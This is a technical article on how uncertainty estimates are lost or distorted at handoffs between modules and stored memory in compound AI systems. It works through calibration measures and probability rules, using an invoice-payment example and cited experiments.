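# How uncertainty passes between the modules and stored memory of compound AI systems

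## Modules, handoffs and stored state: the basic concepts

A compound AI system is software that produces its result through several interacting parts, at least one of which is a large language model, a neural network that generates text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Such a system might search a company's documents, give the passages it finds to a language model, query a database, have a second model check the draft answer, and save a note for the next request. Each part can be wrong, and engineers can often estimate how likely that is. But each part passes its result to the next without that estimate unless a developer designs the connection to carry it.

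*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty were designed almost entirely for one question and one answer. In a compound system, the answer is often the input to another step.

The term "compound AI system" is recent. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces it to a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, which described a trend towards getting better performance from combinations of components than from a language model alone. The paper counts retrievers, tools, agents and long-term memory among the components, and leaves out work that only trains the model further. Other writers speak of multi-agent systems, language model pipelines or language model programs. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) finds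 that these names overlap and uses "compound AI system" for all of them. A module is any one part of such a system, such as a retriever, a model call, a tool or a checker.

### Where one output becomes another input

Lee and colleagues describe a compound AI system as a directed graph, with modules as the nodes and possible data paths as the arrows. For module i they write

Yᵢ = fᵢ(Xᵢ; Θᵢ).

Module i applies its operation fᵢ to the input Xᵢ, using settings Θᵢ such as model weights or a prompt, and produces the output Yᵢ. Xᵢ consists of the outputs Yⱼ of all modules that currently have an active arrow into module i, joined end to end. Whether an arrow is active can depend on the query and on intermediate results, so one system may take different routes for different requests. Some graphs contain loops, for instance when several models debate over multiple rounds.

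This notation has no separate term for uncertainty. If module j gave two answers nearly equal probability and passed on the likelier one, module i can account for the near-tie only if Yⱼ includes it.

In running software, the arrows are orchestration code, which calls the models, retrievers, checks and tools in sequence. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), two patterns dominate in practice. In retrieval-augmented generation, the code fetches documents and appends them to the model's input. In prompt chaining, a developer specifies which prompts feed which later steps and what output format each must produce. Uncertainty can disappear here simply because the format has no field for a confidence figure.

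A handoff is the point where one module's output becomes another's input. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, add that a handoff does more than share information, because the receiving module may execute what it gets or build on it as a premise. In their examples, a tool call can hide doubt about whether the tool suits the task, a retrieved passage can hide doubt about whether the evidence covers the question, and a structured field can hide doubt about whether its value is correct.

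Lee and colleagues' graph runs from a query to an answer, but many systems also keep information after answering that a later run reads. Persistent state is anything a system stores that later steps or later runs read. The survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways uncertainty from one run can reach the next through such storage. The uncertainty can determine which artefacts the system keeps, such as examples, labels or generated outputs, or it can change the decision logic, such as the threshold above which a case goes to a reviewer. Either kind of storage is a delayed handoff, in which the run that produced the entry has ended by the time the second module reads it.

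### An invoice and a payment limit

Suppose an assistant decides whether a company may pay a $20,000 invoice. The supplier contract sets a payment limit. An extractor, the first module, reads the limit as $50,000 with probability 0.8 and as $5,000 with probability 0.2. A reasoner, the second module, compares the invoice with the limit and decides. A memory then stores the limit so the system does not have to reread the contract for the next invoice.

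The two readings differ by one zero, and the invoice amount falls between them, so the company is allowed to pay under only one of them. The example contains a handoff within the run, from extractor to reasoner, and another across runs, from the memory to whatever module handles the next invoice.

It also separates local confidence from system-level confidence. Local confidence is a module's confidence in its own output, assuming its input is correct. Given a limit of 50,000, the reasoner's comparison is easy, so its local confidence can be close to 1. System-level confidence is the probability that the system's final result is right, counting every earlier doubt, including the extractor's 0.2. Inherited uncertainty is the part of the reasoner's uncertainty that comes from the extractor or from a stored entry. Local confidence can therefore mislead. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026), a paper on systems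 of several communicating models, makes this point about outputs that rely on a contaminated upstream context.

### The main uncertainty signals

An uncertainty signal is any recorded quantity or wording that a later module uses as evidence of how uncertain something is. This definition, which follows Xia and colleagues, excludes a probability in a log that no later step reads.

*Token probability* is the probability the language model assigned to each token as it generated the text. A developer can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole answer. This requires no extra generation, but the model's provider has to expose the probabilities. Length distorts the score because, as Lin and colleagues note, longer outputs accumulate more log-loss, so a measure may seem to predict errors when it mostly tracks length.

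*Entropy over sampled answers*, or semantic entropy, measures how widely several sampled answers to the same question spread over groups of answers with the same meaning. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" fall into one group, so ten differently worded answers that all name Paris give an entropy of zero, while an even split between two cities gives one bit. Sampling k answers takes about k times as much compute as generating one. Actions are harder to group than sentences, because whether two tool calls are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task.

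*Stated confidence* is what a model writes when asked how sure it is. It requires little extra computation and works with any model that returns text, so it is common in systems built on closed commercial models. Lin and colleagues report that models are systematically overconfident and tend to give high, round figures. The phrasing of the request also affects the result.

*Retrieval scores* come from the search step. Chen and colleagues describe the standard method, in which the retriever turns the query and each chunk of text into vectors and ranks the chunks by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A score of 0.8 means that the query and chunk are close together, but it is not the probability that the chunk is correct or that the retrieved set contains what the question needs.

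*Verifier scores* come from a module that checks another module's work, often a second language model acting as a judge. The meaning of a score depends on what the module checks. For example, a high score for agreement with the retrieved documents is little evidence that those documents are up to date.

A signal can be a single number, but Xia and colleagues also include probability intervals, sets of candidate distributions and diagnostic labels. A written hedge counts too. The carrier is the form in which uncertainty travels with an output. It can be a number, a hedge, a list of alternatives or a hidden vector, which is part of the model's internal numerical state.

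### How good is a signal?

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct answers. Of 100 answers to which the system gave 0.8, 80 should be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If every answer has a confidence of 0.9 and 70 percent are right, the error is 0.2. Lin and colleagues warn that the number and width of the bins affect the value and can change which method scores best.

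Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A system that is right 80 percent of the time and assigns every answer a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help identify the wrong answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that missing ability. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A signal with no information gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them all would leave it at 0.75 but change the calibration.

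The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. A confidence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so the system that always reports 0.8 and is right 80 percent of the time averages 0.16. Another system with the same accuracy might report 1.0 on half its answers, all of them right, and 0.6 on the other half, of which 60 percent are right. Both systems are calibrated, but the second averages 0.12 because it gives higher confidence to the answers that are more likely to be right.

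All of these measures need a record of which outputs were right. Someone may eventually learn whether a final answer was right, but intermediate steps, such as reading a limit from a contract, often have no correctness labels. A score computed on final decisions can't replace these labels because it doesn't measure whether the intermediate step was right.

### Estimating, calibrating, passing on, re-estimating

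In their survey, Xia and colleagues distinguish several activities in work on uncertainty by what happens to the signal. Estimation produces the signal, as when the extractor arrives at 0.8 and 0.2. Calibration corrects its size against outcomes. If readings with a reported 0.8 turned out right only 70 percent of the time, an engineer could map 0.8 to 0.7. Communication puts the signal into a form that a person can interpret. Propagation moves it across a boundary where its form, scope, user or purpose changes. Xia and colleagues add that a score copied from place to place has not propagated until a later consumer uses it to influence what happens next.

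Shi and colleagues also distinguish passing uncertainty on from re-estimating it. If the reasoner receives both readings with their probabilities, the handoff has passed on the extractor's uncertainty. If it receives only "50,000", it can still assess whether that figure is plausible, perhaps by comparing it with other clauses in the contract. This is re-estimation, which means judging afresh how reliable a received output is, without the sender's own uncertainty. Re-estimation can catch errors, but it cannot be relied on to recover the alternative reading of 5,000, which the extractor had found and the handoff dropped.

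### Describing a signal in full

The number 0.8 alone leaves much unspecified, so Xia and colleagues propose recording its context too. They write an uncertainty statement as u = ⟨s, o, d, r, (a, c)⟩. The table defines each entry and applies it to the extractor's uncertainty when the reasoner uses it.

| Entry | Question | Values that recur in the literature | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, signal | What is available for use? | Probability, interval, label, disagreement among samples | 0.8 for 50,000 and 0.2 for 5,000 |
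| o, object of concern | What is it about? | An output, a missing prerequisite, the operating conditions | The payment limit read from the contract |
| d, decision role | What is it used for? | Diagnosis, control of the current run, adaptation across runs, communication, assurance | Control: pay, refuse or check first |
| r, reuse locus | Where is it held? | Inside the model, in system state, in front of a person, in lasting records | A field in the state of the run |
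| a, attribution | Whose uncertainty does it express? | Model, surrounding system, human, auditor or similar | The extractor's |
| c, consumer | Who acts on it? | The same range of actors | The reasoner |

The survey's worked example is a policy assistant. An employee asks whether she may approve a laptop purchase for a contractor under the travel budget policy, and the retrieved passages say little about contractors. While drafting, the model has an internal confidence in its draft. The system then turns this confidence into a score that it can use to branch or escalate, so the locus moves from the model to system state and the consumer becomes the system. If support remains weak, the employee sees a warning that coverage of contractor exceptions looks incomplete. The warning differs from the score in every entry. It concerns a missing prerequisite instead of the draft, its purpose is to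 inform instead of to steer, and it expresses the system's uncertainty to a person. If such cases accumulate, a governance record may include a note that contractor questions often need escalation, and the uncertainty is then about operating conditions.

Xia and colleagues call the scheme a descriptive abstraction for comparing systems. It has no rules for calculating with uncertainty, but it offers a way to notice when a number stays the same while its meaning changes. The decision role is especially useful here because different uses require different qualities. A signal used for diagnosis mainly has to put doubtful cases in a useful order, which AUROC measures, whereas a signal that controls a run has to behave reliably at a particular threshold. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, document a move from diagnostic scores, which developers attach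 to finished answers, towards control signals, which trigger a tool call, a clarifying question or a second attempt while the system is still working.

### The places that matter most

Uncertainty moves through a compound system at many points, and Xia and colleagues judge three kinds to be the most consequential. They base this on reading across the literature and did not measure how much error arises at each. *Handoff boundaries* matter because the signal has to change form for its next consumer, as it does between the extractor and the reasoner. *Control points* matter because the signal triggers an action there, and developers do not always check that it is good enough for that action. In the invoice example, the control point is the decision to pay, to refuse or to ask someone to look at the contract.

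*Persistence points are* the places where the system stores information for later use. Uncertainty that was local and temporary can then affect other runs and other users, who may be unable to trace it to the original estimate. If the memory stores only "limit: 50,000", the module that handles the next invoice receives neither the 0.2 nor any sign that there was a second reading.

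## Why calibrated modules do not make a calibrated system

When the assistant decides on the $20,000 invoice, the reasoner receives a single limit, 50,000, and answers "pay" with a confidence of 0.95. The remaining 0.05 covers problems unrelated to the limit, such as another clause that forbids this kind of purchase. Even if the extractor's 0.8 for this limit is calibrated, and the reasoner's 0.95 is calibrated on contracts whose limit really is 50,000, a system that reports 0.95 as its own confidence is badly overconfident.

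### Averaging over the possible inputs

The reasoner's 0.95 is a local confidence, the probability that "pay" is right given a limit of 50,000. The company needs the system-level confidence. The law of total probability connects the two:

P(answer right) = Σₓ P(answer right | x) · P(x)

The sum runs over every value x that the input might really have, and P(x) is the probability the earlier module gave that value. If the limit is 5,000, paying $20,000 is almost always wrong, but a manager may have approved an exception, so let "pay" be right with probability 0.05 in that case. The system-level confidence is then

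0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77.

So the system reports a confidence of 0.95 but is right 77 percent of the time. Over 100 such invoices, the company would expect 5 wrong payments but get 23.

The gap of 0.18 equals 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.05), which is the probability of the other reading times the amount by which that reading lowers the probability that "pay" is right. For a $3,000 invoice, which both limits allow, "pay" might be right with probability 0.95 under either reading, and the extractor's uncertainty would not matter. No fixed discount for upstream uncertainty can work, because the right correction depends on the decision as well as on the extractor's confidence.

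Philosophers who study rational belief have a name for this calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the ordinary rule, conditionalization, for someone who becomes certain of some evidence E: the new probability of any statement is its old probability given E. A reasoner that treats 50,000 as a fact follows this rule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised it to evidence that is less than certain:

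P_new(A) = Σᵢ P(A | Eᵢ) · P_new(Eᵢ)

The Eᵢ are the competing possibilities, here the two limits. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* compares the two rules in a worked example with seven cities that might be the target of an attack. Three are in Ohio, with prior probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. If an investigator learns for certain that the target is in Ohio, the probability of Columbus rises from 0.10 to 0.10/0.30, or one third. If a tip only makes Ohio 80 percent likely, Jeffrey's rule gives Columbus 0.8 × 1/3, or about 0.27.

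According to the philosopher Trpin, a common justification for Jeffrey's rule is a proof that anyone who updates differently is open to a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. The rule requires that the new evidence leave each P(A | Eᵢ) unchanged, though it may change how likely each Eᵢ is. A faint scan could violate this requirement. If the extractor is unsure of the limit because the whole page is hard to read, the reasoner may also have missed a clause on that page, and 0.95 is then too high even if the limit is 50,000.

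Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, apply the same sum to chained language model calls. They treat each intermediate text as a random variable and write the probability of an answer A to a question Q as

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q),

where T is an intermediate "thought", such as a line of reasoning written before the answer. No system can sum over all possible texts. Dohan and colleagues describe the most common shortcut as a search for the single most probable T, which then stands in for the whole sum. The invoice system does this when it passes on only "50,000".

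Committing to one value can change the decision as well as the confidence. Suppose the extractor reads a worse scan as 50,000 with probability 0.4, 5,000 with probability 0.3 and 8,000 with probability 0.3. The most probable reading still allows the payment. But if "pay" is right with probability 0.95 under the 50,000 limit and 0.05 under either lower limit, its overall probability of being right is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.41, so the company should refuse.

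Sampling is a better approximation. The system draws a reading of the limit, runs the reasoner on it, and repeats. In the original example, if both modules sample in proportion to their probabilities, about 77 of 100 runs end in "pay", which estimates the average without computing the sum directly. Dohan and colleagues describe one such method, self-consistency, which samples several thoughts and keeps the most common answer. The vote returns only "pay", so a developer who wants the confidence has to keep the 77 percent as well. Their position paper tests only one inference method, rejection sampling, which discards samples that fail a condition. They call efficient inference the core technical challenge.

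Methods for passing uncertainty between modules predate large language models. Earlier language-processing software ran in stages, for example a parser followed by a module that labelled who did what to whom, and each stage usually passed on only its best analysis. In 2006, Finkel, Manning and Ng modelled such a pipeline as a Bayesian network, in which each stage's output is a random variable that depends on earlier ones. They used random sampling to find the most likely final output. Each stage could pass on a different candidate in each sample, so an analysis ranked second at an early stage could still lead to the final output.

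### What the next module was calibrated on

In the invoice example, multiplying the two confidences gives 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, which is very close to 0.77. This works because the reasoner's 0.95 assumes a correct limit. If a developer instead calibrated the reasoner on live traffic, where the limits it receives are sometimes wrong, it would report 0.77 for cases like this one. Multiplying that by 0.8 would give 0.62 and count the extractor's uncertainty twice. The same mistake can happen when a system reads back its own stored conclusions. Anyone combining two confidence figures needs to know whether the second module's calibration data contained the first module's errors.

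Calibrated modules usually do not make a calibrated system, because teams often develop modules separately and test each one on clean inputs. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules*, measured the consequences in numerical systems with two modules. They calibrated the second module on correct intermediate values, so its prediction intervals should have contained the true number 90 percent of the time. In a simulated system with noisy upstream outputs, the intervals contained it 74.6 percent of the time. In another system, where one module estimated depth from photographs of building interiors and the next used the depth maps to predict how far two views overlapped, the figure was 27.5 percent. Intervals calibrated on the errors of the whole system contained the true number 89.8 percent of the time in the first system and 90.9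 percent in the second.

The low figures come from a method that already corrects for part of the problem by reweighting the calibration data to resemble the inputs the second module actually receives. This addresses unfamiliar inputs, but a prediction that is perfect for a wrong depth map can still be wrong for the photographs. Similarly, in the invoice example, "pay" is a good answer given a limit of 50,000 but a bad one given the contract. The size of the shortfall Gong and colleagues report won't carry over to other systems, since it depends on how inaccurate the upstream module is, and neither of their systems used a language model.

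A threshold can break calibration even if every input that passes it is correct. Suppose 60 of every 100 contracts are short standard forms and 40 are long documents full of exceptions. Given the correct limit, the reasoner decides correctly on 99 percent of the short contracts and 89 percent of the long ones, or 95 percent overall. Its stated confidence is always 0.95, so it is calibrated.

The developer then adds a rule that sends the limit straight to the reasoner if the extractor's confidence is at least 0.9. Otherwise, a person rereads the contract before the same reasoner decides. Clear readings come mostly from short contracts, so perhaps 54 short and 4 long ones take the direct route. The reasoner is now right about 98 percent of the time on the direct route and 90 percent on the other, but it still reports 0.95 on both. The reasoner hasn't changed, but its 0.95 was correct for the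 original mix of contracts, and the threshold has split that mix.

If the extractor's confidence is calibrated at every level, it stays calibrated when the system discards readings below a threshold, because 90 percent of the readings scored 0.9 are still right. But a score that is correct only on average does not stay correct. Suppose two readings each have an 80 percent chance of being right, and the extractor scores one 0.7 and the other 0.9. The scores average 0.8, but a threshold of 0.85 keeps only the reading whose score is too high. Selecting readings by a different score, such as a verifier's, causes a similar problem, because the readings that the verifier accepts may be right more or less often than the extractor's confidence indicates.

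### Several inputs that must all be right

Many decisions depend on more than one uncertain input. Suppose the assistant also needs the contract's expiry date and the supplier's account number, and that each of the three readings is right with probability 0.8. If the errors are independent, all three are right with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51.

Without independence, the three figures of 0.8 fix only a range. Each reading is wrong 20 percent of the time. If no two errors ever fall on the same contract, 60 percent of contracts contain an error and only 40 percent are entirely right. If all the errors fall on the same contracts, 80 percent are entirely right. For n inputs with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the general bounds are

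max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

If ten inputs each have a 0.8 probability of being right, the probability that all ten are right is 0.11 if their errors are independent, but it can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8 if the dependence between them is unknown. These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, and they widen quickly as inputs are added. Better calibration of the individual inputs cannot narrow this range, because it doesn't show how often their errors occur together.

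For two inputs, one more number is enough. Lin and colleagues give the formula

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. With both probabilities at 0.8, this becomes 0.64 + 0.16ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.72. The lower bound of 0.60 corresponds to ρ = −0.25, since two events that are each this likely cannot be more negatively correlated. For three or more inputs, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the result.

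### Why errors in a run occur together

One reason calibrated modules do not make a calibrated system is that their errors can share a cause. A blurred page can lead to errors in both the limit and the expiry date, and a model that misreads one kind of table will probably misread the next table of that kind. Another reason is that later steps build on earlier outputs. Xia and colleagues use the term "cascading failure" for cases in which a system commits a poorly supported intermediate result to its state, sends it to a tool or uses it to justify a later decision.

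There may be a further reason when the modules are language models, because text they wrote earlier is part of the input for what they write next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a deliberately easy task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with integers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

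If each step succeeded independently with the same probability p, a run of t steps would be free of mistakes with probability pᵗ. At p = 0.99, that probability would fall below one half after 69 steps. In this experiment, first-turn accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy later in the run. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns.

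To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled long, error-free histories almost perfectly, but they also got worse when the histories contained errors.

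The performance of Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write out reasoning before each answer, stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier history helped the other models, but asking them to verify their answers only partly fixed the problem. The task is artificial and the models date from 2025, though Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on more realistic agent benchmarks. The risk is probably greatest in systems that use small or non-thinking models for routine steps.

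*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) finds a related effect in small models that call tools, which could become more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. Including the failed call in the error message, as Python does by default, raised this tendency by another 0.71 nats (a logarithmic unit), or roughly a doubling. The effect grew by 3.33 nats when the same call had failed twice, and by 4.03 after three failures. The paper attributes this more to the text of the failed call in the model's input than to the meaning of the error message. A retry is therefore less useful than an independent second attempt. If each attempt fails 20 percent of the time, two independent attempts both fail in 4 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent when the second simply repeats the first.

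### From single steps to the whole run

Lin and colleagues build a formal argument on this dependence, distinguishing two kinds of calibration. Confidence in each step is judged by whether the step achieves its local goal, while an estimate of the whole run's reliability is judged by whether the run eventually succeeds. The estimate for the run must be calibrated separately at every checkpoint, so overconfidence late in a run cannot cancel out underconfidence early on.

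A system can be miscalibrated even when each of its steps is calibrated. For example, two systems might each have two steps whose success depends on one fair coin flip. In the first system, both steps succeed only on heads. In the second, one step succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails. Every step succeeds half the time, so a constant confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step. Multiplying the confidences gives either system an estimated 0.25 chance of success, but the first succeeds half the time and the second never does. Testing the steps individually cannot distinguish the two systems.

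There is a product that always works, provided that any failed step ruins the run. If R is the probability that the whole run succeeds, then

R = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

where qₖ is the probability that step k succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. The usual mistake is to use pₖ instead, the success rate of step k over all runs, including those that have already gone wrong. Lin and colleagues show that the two differ by

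qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) / Rₖ₋₁).

Here Rₖ₋₁ is the probability that all steps before k succeeded, and ρₖ is the correlation between success at step k and an error-free run up to that point. With pₖ = 0.8 and a modest correlation of 0.2, the gap is 0.04 if 80 percent of runs are still error-free, and 0.16 if only 20 percent are. The same correlation therefore produces a much larger gap late in a run, when few error-free runs remain from which to estimate it. In a 20-step example, Lin and colleagues' bound on the total error exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

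If a mistake at one step makes later mistakes more likely, multiplying the steps' average accuracies underestimates the system's reliability. Suppose the first step succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the second succeeds 90 percent of the time after a success but only 50 percent after a failure. The second step's average accuracy is 82 percent, so the product is about 66 percent. But the second step's failures are concentrated in runs where the first step has already failed, and both steps succeed in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of runs.

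Positive dependence therefore cannot explain why a system that multiplies its confidences is badly overconfident. Lin and colleagues point out that the confidences a system reports are not the average accuracies in the formula, even if each step is calibrated, and that the error from this mismatch and the error from dependence can have opposite signs. An engineer who finds overconfidence should check the reported confidences first. Few studies have measured the dependence directly, though Lin and colleagues found it to be positive in a game environment. Entropy summed over the steps cannot replace R, because an agent with several equally good next actions has high entropy but little risk.

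Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a successful step. If the extractor reads a limit of $50,000 when the true limit is $60,000, the reading is wrong but harmless, because both limits allow the $20,000 payment. One could instead label a step successful whenever the run can still succeed after it. The product rule then holds by construction, and the second coin example no longer applies, because a first step that makes failure certain doesn't count as a success. But nobody can observe this label while the system is running, so it has to be estimated, which is the original problem.

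### When a later check helps

The argument so far mostly assumes that a failed step ruins the run. Real systems can recover by retrying searches, rereading documents and using verifiers, and Lin and colleagues state that their product results do not cover agents that do this. Later modules may catch many earlier errors, but whether they do depends on a few quantities that a developer can measure.

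Let a be the system's accuracy before the check. The check flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, and the system replaces every flagged answer. Let r be the probability that the replacement for a wrong answer is right, and w the probability that the replacement for a right answer is wrong. The check raises accuracy if

(1 − a) · d · r > a · f · w.

The left side is the share of cases the check corrects, and the right side is the share it changes from right to wrong. If the invoice system can only pay or refuse, and reverses every flagged decision, then r and w are both 1. The table starts from an accuracy of 0.77.

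| Check | Wrong answers flagged (d) | Right answers flagged (f) | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.77 |
| Good detection, few false alarms | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Good detection, more false alarms | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Weak detection, few false alarms | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.74 |

At an accuracy of 0.77, the check has to flag wrong answers at more than about 3.3 times the rate of right ones (0.77/0.23) to help. At an accuracy of 0.95, the ratio must exceed 19. A check that helps a weak system can harm a strong one because the strong one has more right answers to spoil. If flagged cases go to a person who always decides correctly, w is zero and detecting any wrong answers helps. The first check in the table would then raise accuracy to 0.91, and the person would review about 22 percent of invoices.

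The information given to the verifier limits d. Of the 23 wrong payments in every 100, 4 are wrong for some other reason even though the limit really is 50,000. In the other 19, the limit is actually 5,000. A verifier that receives only the invoice and "limit: 50,000" can catch at most the first 4, so it cannot raise accuracy above 0.81. A verifier that rereads the contract might also catch the other 19, unless it also misreads 5,000 as 50,000.

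*Cross-Context Review* (2026) also describes a finding by Tsui that language models fail to correct errors in their own output but succeed when the same errors arrive as external input. Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, this "blind spot" averaged 64.5 percent. If it removed the same share of a check's detections, d in the first row of the table would fall from 0.6 to about 0.21, and the check would lower accuracy instead of raising it. The paper also cites evidence that self-correction sometimes turns right answers into wrong ones, which raises f. It proposes reviewing the output in a fresh session, where the model receives it as external input. The paper does not measure the blind spot directly, so the idea that a fresh session helps by avoiding it remains a hypothesis.

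A check can also improve the system's confidence without changing any answer. Dohan and colleagues treat a verifier's verdict as an observation and condition the rest of the model on it. With d = 0.6 and f = 0.1, a right answer passes with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 2.25 and raises the confidence from 0.77 to 0.88. A second pass would raise it to 0.94 if the two checks' errors were independent. If the second check uses the same model, prompt and input, it will tend to pass the same wrong answers, so the confidence should stay close to 0.88.

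## What is lost or changed at a handoff

The verifier misses some wrong payments because it receives only "limit: 50,000". An engineer can check a system for this problem by comparing what the sending module had before the handoff with what the receiving module gets. Sometimes the uncertainty signal is missing, and sometimes a score arrives intact but the receiver uses it as evidence about something else.

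### Choices without their alternatives

Shi and colleagues describe the loss with a simple model. Before it commits, the sender has a probability distribution π over possible outputs, such as search queries or values for a field. The interface applies a function Φ that returns just one of them,

y* = Φ(π),

and the receiver gets only y*. In their example, a module chooses between three search queries. In one case its probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another they are 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The interface sends the first query both times, so the search tool receives the same input after a firm decision as after a near-tie. Shi and colleagues call this interface collapse.

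They suggest the entropy of π as a rough measure of how much disappears. It is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, almost the maximum for three options. But the number of bits lost is a poor guide to the harm, which depends on whether one of the missing alternatives would change what the receiver does. If the extractor is evenly split between limits of 50,000 and 60,000, the handoff loses a full bit, yet the company can pay a $20,000 invoice under either limit. The split of 0.8 and 0.2 between 50,000 and 5,000 loses only 0.72 bits but leads to 19 wrong payments in 100.

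A tool's exact result can leave out the model's uncertainty about the input it sent. Suppose the invoice names "Meyer Ltd", and the supplier database lists two companies with that name. The model assigns one of them a probability of 0.55 and sends its ID to the database. The database returns the correct account number for that ID, but nothing in the reply shows that the model considered the other company almost as likely.

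Summaries have a similar effect. In an example constructed by Shi and colleagues, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the summary for the next module says only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany. A checker that looks for support for each statement will find that support but miss the omission of Howard. The system should have asked which composer the user meant.

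Shi and colleagues use the term "confidence laundering" for cases where a doubtful output looks reliable downstream because it arrives in a clean, valid form. In the invoice system, a format check might require the limit to be a positive whole number. The value 50,000 passes, and the log records the field as valid. A later module or a person reading the log may then treat the amount as confirmed, although the check tested only its format.

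Interface collapse needs no experiment to establish it, because the definition of Φ already implies that different distributions can produce the same output. Whether a tidy format makes receivers trust an output more is a further, empirical question. To answer it, researchers would have to present the same doubtful content in tidy and untidy forms. Shi and colleagues' main experiment does not test this.

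### How much doubt the answer reveals

Shi and colleagues' main experiment tests how well a downstream predictor can detect the sender's uncertainty from different kinds of handoff. It uses HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require facts from several sources, but without the Wikipedia paragraphs that normally come with the questions. Instead, a small language model, Qwen-1.5B, writes a search query, receives titles and snippets from the web search service Tavily, and answers from those.

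They sampled 20 such answers per question, grouped them by meaning and calculated the semantic entropy. They labelled questions with high entropy "high uncertainty". The predictor then had to recover this label from one of four handoffs.

| What the predictor received | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.618 | 0.703 |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 0.767 |
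| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| Answer and a hidden vector from the sending model | 0.874 | 0.893 |

A predictor given only the answer does a little better than chance, and every added signal helps. But the accuracy figures look better than they are. In a set of 600 questions divided equally by difficulty, Shi and colleagues found high uncertainty on 78 percent of the easy questions, 82 percent of the medium and 77 percent of the hard. If the table uses the same labels, a predictor that always outputs "high uncertainty" would be right 79 percent of the time. The first two handoffs fall below that, and the written description only matches it. The same predictor would score no better than chance on AUROC, so AUROC is the better column to compare.

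The shares for the three difficulty levels are so similar that a receiver could not have inferred the sender's uncertainty from the difficulty of the question.

The experiment's labels record whether the model's answers varied, so they don't identify errors that the model repeats. If a smudge makes a limit of 5,000 look like 50,000, the extractor may read 50,000 in all 20 samples. The entropy would then be zero, and the case would be labeled "low uncertainty". Even a handoff that preserved this signal perfectly would give the reasoner no sign of the error. The table therefore shows how well each handoff preserves information about the model's instability, and the connection between instability and error needs separate evidence.

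The labels also complicate the comparison between numbers and hidden vectors. Shi and colleagues derive each label from the spread of the 20 answers, mainly by applying a cut-off to the entropy. A handoff that included the entropy would therefore recover the label almost perfectly from a single number. The AUROC of 0.667 shows that their particular score was poor, but it doesn't establish that any single number would be. A better objection to sending the entropy is that obtaining it requires generating 20 answers.

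Model size is another limit. Shi and colleagues chose a small model because a stronger one might answer most questions consistently and leave too few uncertain cases to study. The figures will probably differ for much larger models, but the mathematical argument still applies because it doesn't depend on the model.

The predictor also did not have to act on the uncertainty it detected, such as by searching again or asking for help. In a separate comparison that comes closer to testing this, Shi and colleagues report that downstream overconfidence was lower in every language model they evaluated when an uncertainty signal accompanied the upstream output. They do not describe the task, the signal or the measure of overconfidence for this comparison, so it is weak evidence for the direction of the effect and does not indicate its size.

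### Measuring both ends of a handoff

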